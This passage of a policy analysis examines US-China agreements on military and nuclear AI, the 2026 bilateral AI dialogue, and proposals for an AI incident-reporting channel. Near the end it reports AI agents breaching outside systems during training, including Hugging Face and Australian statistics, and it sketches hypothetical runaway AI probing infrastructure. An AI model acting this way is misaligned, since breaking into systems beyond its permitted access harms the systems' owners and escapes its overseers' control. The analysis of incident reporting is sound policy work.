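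Whether the Lima statement covers the launch itself depends on when the decision takes place. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. If a leader switched on a version without the crew during a crisis, he could claim to have made the decision at that moment, although he would not know whether or when the missiles would launch. The statement does not clearly rule out such a system.

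The statement also does not cover AI that makes nuclear weapons more vulnerable to attack. Software that found hidden submarines or mobile launchers could make a government fear losing its arsenal to a surprise attack. That fear might push its leader to use nuclear weapons early, even though a human would still be making the decision.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

The terms of the Shenzhen understanding are much less clear. On November 20, 2026, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways: people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." He cited no document in these remarks.

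China's published accounts of the meeting do not confirm any of this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control," without mentioning armed forces. The fuller Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains the same sentence and nothing more on the subject. It also reports that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence," and names four Chinese officials who attended, none of them from the armed forces.

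Xi was also repeating an earlier statement. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had used the phrase about human control with Trump in September. The phrase applies to all AI, including chatbots and factory robots, so it can be read as including a military promise, but Beijing can still say it made none.

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more definite. Or Xi may have said what Bessent reported and Chinese officials left it out of the readout, perhaps because the army had not worked out what it would mean. Either way, the Shenzhen understanding rests on weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which appeared in both governments' accounts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in late November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

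Bessent's three descriptions also promise different things. The invented cases below show how much depends on which one the leaders had in mind.

| Would the words require a person? | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A navy begins a blockade of Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent shuts down a city's power grid | Yes | Probably | Only if a cyberattack counts as an operation |
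| On the tenth day of a war, 500 drones attack a port | Yes | Probably | Only if this counts as a new operation |
| One drone finds and destroys a radar truck | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Yes | No | No |

The first description conflicts with weapons both navies already have. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, because a person would be too slow. Chinese warships have similar guns. Trump and Xi surely did not mean to give these up, so either "any" was used loosely or turning on the gun counts as human involvement.

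The third description is the easiest to satisfy. No government is likely to let software start a war, so a rule about launching operations would mostly confirm what leaders already intend to do. Once a president had approved a campaign, the rule might allow machines to make every later decision in it.

The second description falls between them, and nobody has defined "major." A government could measure it by the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the value of the target or the risk of a wider war. The results can differ widely. If a single drone sank an uncrewed patrol boat off Kaohsiung, the sinking would be minor by the first three measures and possibly major by the fourth.

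### Ways for a person to be involved

Even if the two governments agreed on which actions were major, they would still have to agree on what the person does. There are at least four possibilities, from the most demanding to the least:

1. A person examines each target and approves each strike.
2. A person approves a plan, such as attacking any warship in a certain area before noon, and the machine picks the targets.
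3. The machine picks targets and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
4. A person switches the system on or writes its rules, and has no further part.

Bessent's wording would fit any of the four arrangements. Military writers call the first having a human "in the loop" and the third having a human "on the loop."

The value of having a person approve each strike depends on how much time that person has. In the Chinese trial with one soldier and 200 drones, the soldier would have three seconds for each target if every drone found one within ten minutes. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a program called Lavender, often just to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report. At 20 seconds per target, the soldier with 200 drones would need more than an hour.

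A careful commander who approves a plan in advance may exercise more control than a hurried operator who approves every strike. The commander can limit the area, the time and the kinds of targets, and consult lawyers and intelligence officers about them. The danger is that circumstances may change after the plan is approved, for example if a ferry enters the area or a ceasefire begins.

An operator who can stop a weapon can deal with some of its unexpected behavior, but only if the operator notices the problem and the radio link still works. Jamming could easily cut that link around Taiwan. To keep a promise that someone can always stop a weapon, the weapon would have to return, or at least hold its fire, when it loses contact, which would give the enemy a reason to jam it.

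For these reasons many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control," which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They usually mean that the person understands the weapon, has enough information and time to judge the attack, and can refuse to carry it out. The American government has long resisted the phrase, and neither presidential statement includes the word "meaningful."

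### How the statements fit American and Chinese policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person in the loop, though it is sometimes read that way. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

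A weapon that selects its own targets can comply with the directive if a commander understands it and uses it sensibly. The Shenzhen understanding would require the Pentagon to change nothing on the loosest reading, but to abandon weapons that its Autonomous Warfare Command is likely to want on the strictest.

China has sounded stricter than the United States, but it defines autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In 2018 its diplomats told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese paper that year said such weapons had five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to do things their makers did not expect. An army is unlikely to want a weapon with all five. A drone that hunted tanks by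 itself but had an off switch would fall outside the definition, so China could support the ban and still build nearly all the autonomous weapons the Pentagon is building.

The two countries' records on international texts show the same caution:

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action at the military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
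| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Blueprint from the military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Did not vote for it |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration at the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

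More than 50 countries have endorsed the American-led declaration. It calls on them to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, test it carefully and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, also included the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States left it out of the version that countries endorsed that November. American diplomats were therefore urging China to accept a pledge they had just removed from their own declaration, although the pledge was still US national policy.

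China's position has hardly changed since 2023. It supports general principles and avoids texts that might lead to definitions or binding rules it has not shaped. The American position changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by early 2026 the United States was also avoiding such texts.

The 2025 nuclear vote is the hardest to reconcile with the Lima statement. The resolution addressed the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States voted against it, although its own policy already committed it to much of what the resolution called for. One likely reason is that command, control and communications cover most of the chain from warning to launch, and nuclear powers do not want other countries examining how they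 run it. They were probably willing to promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because that would reveal nothing about their systems, but unwilling to accept outside pressure to explain the rest of the chain.

### The three presidents' declaration

Trump and Xi also met Putin on the day of their Shenzhen meeting, and this time the leaders did issue a text. Xinhua published it as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons.

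The declaration does not mention AI. One more sentence could have extended the Lima promise to Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Xi had already accepted the idea, and it matches what Bessent says Trump and Xi had agreed that same day. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or Putin refused. The omission suggests at least that human control of nuclear weapons was not a priority for the three leaders.

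The promised dialogue may be the most useful part, since China has long refused formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it has no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders made no arms-control commitments, and that Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the line about nuclear war but told them that "we need much more than rhetoric."

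### Whether unverifiable promises are worth making

Kimball's complaint applies to the AI statements as well, and critics can add two more. The first is that no outsider can check them. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a software setting that a technician could change at the start of a war. Countries also guard the programs that advise a president on nuclear war more closely than almost any others.

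The other complaint is that the leaders gave up only options they never wanted. This seems true of the Lima statement. Neither country was known to be planning to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and presidents and party leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves.

The two complaints partly cancel each other out, though. When a promise suits both sides, neither gains much by breaking it, so it needs little verification. Verification matters most when a side could gain by cheating, as it might with autonomous drones in a strait where communications are jammed. A strict version of the Shenzhen understanding would therefore probably need inspectors, but the Lima statement does not.

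Defenders of the statements say that they establish a norm. This may matter more in the future than it does now. If missiles get faster and warning software gets better, an officer or contractor will eventually propose automating part of the response. Because of the Lima statement, that person will have to explain why the country should abandon a promise its president made in public. The statement does less to prevent a slower change, in which leaders keep the decision but come to accept whatever the software recommends.

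Defenders also say, as Sullivan did, that a first step makes later ones possible. The history of the sentence about nuclear war gives them some support. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva in 1985. Both wanted an arms deal and kept negotiators working on one, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But when China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France jointly repeated the sentence almost word for word in January 2022, no comparable effort followed. Within eight weeks Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had put his nuclear forces on higher alert.

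By that standard, Lima has achieved little so far. Biden left office two months later, and Washington then voted against the UN resolution closest to the Lima statement. The Shenzhen understanding has a better chance because the two governments now have a regular dialogue on AI, set up in September 2026 to discuss "risks and benefits," according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It is uncertain whether the dialogue will cover military questions, since civilians lead it on both sides.

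If it does, officials could make the promises more useful without inspecting anything. Beijing could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, in both languages. Each government could tell the other which of its weapons may fire without approval, and what those weapons do when they lose contact. They could also extend the Lima statement to the warning link by promising that no one will raise the alert level of nuclear forces on a computer's warning until a person has checked it against an independent source. Neither side could prove that the other was keeping this promise, but each already fears being misled by a false alarm, so each would have good reason to keep it even if it suspected the other of cheating.

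## The government dialogue on AI begun in 2026

Working out such details would probably fall to the government dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026. By early December it had produced one confirmed meeting of officials and an agreement to set up the incident channel. Washington and Beijing still called the dialogue by different names and wanted different things from it.

### From Beijing to Washington

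Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19 Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not describe an agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent ranked the planned talks on AI "protocols" among the summit's three most important results, alongside those on trade and investment.

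Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails." Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). He added that Nvidia's H200 had also come up, so the presidents were discussing chips and safety together from the start.

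Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. They began after about 18 weeks, on the weekend of September 19 and 20, when American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, in New York. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system at the talks for warning of AI incidents that threaten national security.

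By then AI safety had become an awkward subject in both capitals. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, ChinaTechNews reports, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States.

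Hours before he met Xi at the White House on September 24, Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The two men then talked for about 90 minutes. According to the Chinese readout, which Stan quotes, Xi said that they could continue their dialogue on AI and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI." According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, so Beijing's was then the only official account of Trump's remarks to Xi about AI.

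Trump's post and the Chinese readout conflict less than they appear to. A president can oppose new limits on his own country's labs and still want to discuss risks with the other country. Xi's quoted remarks did not ask either country to restrict its companies.

### The two texts of September

The governments published the results of the visit separately. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on September 25, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed the next day. Their passages on AI are three sentences each and match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together.

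| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
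| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shared term for the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence." The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Beijing kept using "AI" in November, except when its Chinese-language readout described what Trump wanted. There is little sign that China adopted Trump's term, and perhaps Xi merely raised no objection to it.

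The name could cause confusion because Hendrycks and other researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, while Trump's term covers every AI system in use today. A faulty AI program in a power station could cause an "SI incident" under Trump's meaning but not under the researchers', which would leave officials with nothing to report through the channel for now. The two September texts cover the same incidents only if American officials keep to Trump's meaning.

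The American wording, "by" November, allowed a meeting in October and, read strictly, required one before November. The Chinese wording, "in" November, required a meeting during that month. Neither text named the officials who would attend, the topics they would discuss or a date for opening the incident channel.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, according to a ChinaTechNews article, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government seems to have announced a separate round of the dialogue that month.

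This is fairly good evidence that no formal round took place. China's Commerce Ministry had announced the September session within days, and Bessent had good reason to mention a second one when he told CNBC on November 20 what Trump's trip had achieved. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may have decided that the presidents' own conversation counted as the promised exchange. If it did count, they kept the promise only in a weak sense, because two presidents discussing AI among many other subjects cannot compare testing methods or settle how a warning system should work.

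News reports that the Shenzhen summit produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" also warrant some caution. The phrase comes from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

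Xinhua's English version of the Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control. Chinese readouts usually distinguish between what Xi said and what both sides agreed. This one reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it attributes the statement about AI only to Xi. The White House apparently published no readout.

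Trump and Xi therefore seem to have agreed that some guardrails would be desirable, without agreeing on any specific ones. Trump talked about working together on guardrails in May, was reluctant to add new ones in September and favored a minimum in November. His tone had softened since the autumn, but he was no more specific than he had been on the flight home from Beijing. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported is more specific, but Beijing has not confirmed that either.

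The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the trade truce. Those issues will probably take up much of their time. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result on AI is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the whole group. A date for the next session and a list of delegates would be a modest result, but more useful than another promise of guardrails.

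### What each government wants

Bessent described the American aims in his November 10 speech, saying he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for checking advanced models before companies release them and for keeping people in command of AI. In May he had presented the talks mainly as a way to keep powerful models from nonstate actors such as terrorists and criminals.

American and Chinese testers could have a practical exchange about their methods without handing over a model or even a score. To find out whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, testers might give it copies of real software with known flaws, ask it to exploit them, and record how often it succeeds. The result depends heavily on their methods. A team that gives the model an hour and no tools may conclude that it is harmless, even though it might break in if given a week and a set of hacking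 programs.

The timing of the tests matters to Washington because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. If testers find a dangerous ability only after such a model is released, criminals may already have downloaded it. China's internet regulator already vets chatbots, but it has traditionally looked more for banned political content than for help with hacking or weapons.

Some signs suggest that Beijing would accept such an exchange. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that drivers should check their brakes before setting off, which seems to describe testing before release. But the Chinese texts of September and November do not mention testing.

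Xi's main request in September was that the two countries work together to prevent misuse of AI. This overlaps with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, though "misuse" is broad enough to include American hacking or weapons. Xi also told Trump that the right approach was "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other." He did not mention chip controls in that remark, but they are the most obvious way the United States guards against China. Beijing would like the dialogue to make such restrictions harder to justify.

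China also wants recognition as an equal, so Beijing gains status from a regular dialogue with Washington even when the officials agree on nothing. Guo called the two countries "leading AI powers," and Xi stressed that both have strong AI capabilities. Both governments now say they are building a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability," a phrase that Cold War negotiators used for a balance in which neither superpower could gain by attacking first. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected Beijing research institute, wants to apply the idea to AI.

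These aims would require very unequal concessions. Washington mostly wants information and good habits, which China could provide without giving up much. Relief from chip controls would require Washington to give up what it considers its main advantage. The incident channel probably came first because it gave both sides something without changing the controls.

### AI talks under trade officials

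Diplomats and national security officials conducted the 2024 Geneva talks. China's Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue in 2026, but by September the Commerce Ministry was reporting on it and the Treasury secretary was speaking for the United States.

The main benefit of this arrangement is that the meetings take place. The one session in Geneva took six months to arrange, while the trade officials had reached their eighth round by September and had a truce to maintain. Bessent and He Lifeng also report to presidents who follow the trade talks closely, so they can probably get a presidential decision on AI if they need one.

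The obvious drawback is that trade negotiators lack technical expertise, such as how to test whether a model can write malicious software. The American officials best suited to an exchange on testing work at CAISI, the government's testing center, which is part of the Commerce Department rather than the Treasury. Bessent had publicly voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over AI chips, though he played them down in November and told CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions." The negotiators have even less authority over military questions. In September the two armed forces agreed separately to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

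Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks also makes it harder to keep chips out of the AI talks. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, suggested leaving export controls to the economic negotiators, but in September they were meeting in the same round of talks as the AI negotiators. In that setting, the H200 chip is a relevant topic for a Chinese official to raise, and an American official who wants soybean purchases may be tempted to offer something on chips.

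Linking the AI dialogue to trade could give Beijing a reason to cooperate, since Washington could offer tariff cuts in return for work on safety. But the link also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. If it lapses and the trade rounds stop, the AI sessions could stop too, much as climate talks did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The two governments could still separate AI from trade. China's September list includes the AI dialogue and the trade consultation mechanism as different items, so the dialogue could become its own body, with testers, cyber specialists and perhaps military officers. Bessent and He Lifeng could then step in only when the specialists needed a political decision.

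### The dispute over global rules

Washington and Beijing can discuss AI without agreeing on who should make rules for the rest of the world. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supported the new dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. On the day he spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails, Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

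Trump's two statements are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary steps by two governments and "regulation" means rules that an international body could impose. The administration reasons that American companies are ahead, so rules that slow everyone would hurt them the most. It also suspects that an international body would give China and other authoritarian governments influence over American firms.

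China wants the UN at the center of international AI governance. It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The organization would help countries coordinate their AI rules and technical standards and give poorer countries more access to the technology. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan to spread American AI around the world. Xi promoted it to APEC leaders in South Korea that November, after Trump had left the country.

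Beijing has good reasons to prefer this approach. Developing countries have most of the votes at the UN, and many have close ties to China. Free open-weight models appeal to governments that cannot afford American ones. An organization based in Shanghai would also give China a large role in setting standards. But the proposal addresses a real problem, because most countries will use AI they did not build and have little say over how companies test it.

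China's support for global rules also has limits. It has avoided several international texts on military AI that it did not help shape, so its support for UN leadership does not mean it would accept binding UN rules. The United States and China may differ less in practice than in their public statements, since neither seems willing to let an outside body inspect its best models.

The disagreement could still cause problems in the dialogue. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, wants to extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the UN. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. If American and Chinese experts agreed on a good way to test models for hacking ability, Chinese officials might want to offer it to the UN as a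 global standard. That would be the kind of drift Kratsios warned about. The two countries could avoid this by each publishing the method as its own and letting others copy it.

### Advice and doubts from both countries

Chinese experts had been asking for official talks before Trump arrived in Beijing. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving them at Davos in January 2026, and in Munich the next month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. These experts do not speak for the government, but officials probably had little objection to talks.

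Writing just before the May summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share. She had warned that governments could mistake a malfunction for an attack. One of her suggestions was for officials in both capitals to work through the same hypothetical AI incident, together or separately. If the scenario were a runaway program shutting down a port, for example, they might discover that one side would call it an accident while the other would put its forces on alert.

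Sun proposed a longer agenda. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risks. He also wants them to discuss terrorism, faked videos, jobs, climate change, public health and AI agents that escape human control. These subjects are all reasonable, but a dialogue with one confirmed session in its first seven months could not cover them properly.

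Cai wants the talks to focus on serious dangers and insists on reciprocity. In her view, China would share methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone defined. She also worries that governments will use safety as an excuse to restrict ordinary research, cloud services and open-source models. MacCarthy and Schonander, the American analysts who, writing for Brookings, proposed an exchange on testing, would leave China's open models out of the talks as well.

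Leaving them out would make the talks easier but would omit much of what Bessent said in May that he wanted. The two governments could reasonably start with how to test a model before anyone decides whether to publish it, without discussing whether China should publish fewer. But a test may eventually show that a model is too dangerous to publish, and the governments would then have to discuss whether to limit publication.

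| Proposed topic | Analysts in favor | Public position of the governments |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Both agreed to it in September |
| Comparing ways to test models | Xiao, Cai, MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent expects it; Beijing has not confirmed it |
| Exercises based on imaginary incidents | Xiao | No announced plan |
| Detailed limits on AI in nuclear command | Sun, Cai | Nothing more detailed than the Lima statement |
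| Effects of AI on jobs | Sun | No announced plan |

Doubts about the talks began early. In May, the Stanford project DigiChina called the promise of the new channels "uncertain" in its introduction to a set of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Fudan University's AI governance center found that the rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing had not eased, although both governments still saw practical value in talking.

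Some American critics worry more that the talks will help China. McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks Beijing will not negotiate seriously until it has fallen much further behind. Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, made a broader case for caution before Xi's state visit in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026). Harding wanted to judge the summit by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments and whether Trump preserved American leverage.

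The dialogue could plausibly help China. Methods for testing whether a model can hack may also help a developer make it better at hacking. The prestige of the talks benefits Beijing, and American officials might put off new controls to avoid spoiling a summit.

So far, the last of these fears looks exaggerated. The Treasury helped write the November rule on rented computing, and the administration published it three days before Trump met Xi. The risk from sharing test methods is manageable, because experts can discuss how to design and score a test without revealing the most effective ways to make a model attack a system. Much of this work is already public.

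The dialogue does worse on Harding's test of measurable progress. Washington has not given up any chip controls for it, but it has produced little beyond the agreement on an incident channel. Critics would have a much stronger case if Washington relaxed its controls in return for another undefined promise of guardrails. The same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI, so they could be tempted to make that trade.

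## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the dialogue's most practical result so far. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials five days before Washington announced the agreement, and he left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That left very little time to work out how the system should operate, and the announcement describes it in a single sentence.

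### What is public

According to Bessent, either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident. By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later did not provide any of these details.

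The few published words are open to interpretation. The American proposal was for notices of threats to national security, so a government could easily avoid reporting an embarrassing accident by deciding that it posed no such threat. If each side reports only on its own models, it is unclear whether Washington could use the channel to ask about a Chinese model that is behaving strangely.

Officials may have settled some of this in private. If not, all the main choices are still open, and several researchers have suggested how to make them.

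### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Two of the breaches by OpenAI's models are useful tests for any reporting channel. In one, a model reached Australia's Medicare statistics in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that an open-source model from the Chinese lab Z.AI helped contain the agent that broke into Hugging Face. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that some of the year's breaches became public only months later.

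Suppose the models had belonged to a lab in Hangzhou. Engineers at Hugging Face find an intruder working at machine speed from Chinese IP addresses, and a similar one appears in a government system in Canberra. After Volt Typhoon and the 2025 campaign that used Claude, American investigators would very likely suspect the Chinese state. The lab may know the intrusions were accidental, but Washington does not, and Beijing may not either.

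### Four designs for a channel

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and incidents, set up procedures for notices, and review each incident together afterward. A coordinating group would oversee specialized subgroups, which would start work in phases.

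Elmgren also wrote a narrower proposal with Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for sharing only technical facts. It presents its recommendations as provisional.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), written three weeks after the Geneva talks, calls for a hotline for both civilian and military AI. The two countries could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a one-page plan, instead proposes a short report within 48 hours of any incident that passes certain numerical limits.

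| | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Ruhl | 48-hour scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Standing dialogue with subgroups | Dedicated channel, used routinely | Hotline, new or existing | Short reports |
| Military AI | Included, partly through existing defense channels | Left to other channels | Included | Not mentioned |
| Threshold | To be negotiated | Danger that requires an urgent, large-scale response | None stated | Numerical limits |
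| Deadline | To be negotiated | None stated | None stated | 48 hours |
| Obligation to report | To be negotiated | None | Set by a signed agreement | None |

### Defining an incident

Elmgren and Koh give the most careful definition of an AI incident: a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. Excluding these would keep the channel clear for emergencies.

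However, the definition seems to leave out both OpenAI breaches, which did not put anyone in obvious danger. Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to focus on loss of control and unintended effects across borders, and both breaches fit that description well. The regular non-emergency exchanges they recommend might be the place to discuss such cases.

Elmgren and Koh would exclude incidents that are clearly hostile and the work of a state. This changes little for the sending government, since no government will report its own spying. It is harder for the receiving government, because on the day Hugging Face finds the intruder, nobody in Washington knows whether a state sent it. American officials would most want to ask Beijing whether the intruder was China's, but they probably could not, because Elmgren and Koh say the channel is not for deciding who was responsible.

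Ruhl's hotline would be more useful here. In one of his scenarios, China learns that an AI from a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and calls Washington to work out a response. A channel limited to each side's own models would not cover this case, because neither country made the AI.

### Setting a threshold

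The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both China and the United States have joined, offers a good model for a threshold for reporting AI incidents. Governments adopted it five months after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26. The Soviet government had said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. The convention requires a country to notify others at once if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for their safety. The test is the possible effect abroad, so a country can't stay silent just because the damage at home was small.

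The 48-hour scheme is based on damage instead. Governments would report an AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Definite numbers leave less to argue about, but these seem badly chosen. A driverless taxi crash that seriously injured two passengers would qualify, although no foreign government would mistake it for an attack. The Hugging Face breach might qualify only because of the cleanup, which would cost $210,000 if 20 engineers worked on it for seven days at $1,500 a day each.

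| Would a Chinese government have had to send a notice? | Hugging Face | Australian statistics service |
|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Depends on the definitions agreed | Depends on the definitions agreed |
| Elmgren and Koh | No; the channel is voluntary, and the breach probably falls below the definition | No, for the same reasons |
| Ruhl | Probably, if the agreement covered accidents with civilian models | Less clear, since the victim is a third country |
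| 48-hour scheme | No, but the scheme asks for a voluntary report if the loss passed $200,000 | Probably not; a statistics service is hardly critical infrastructure |

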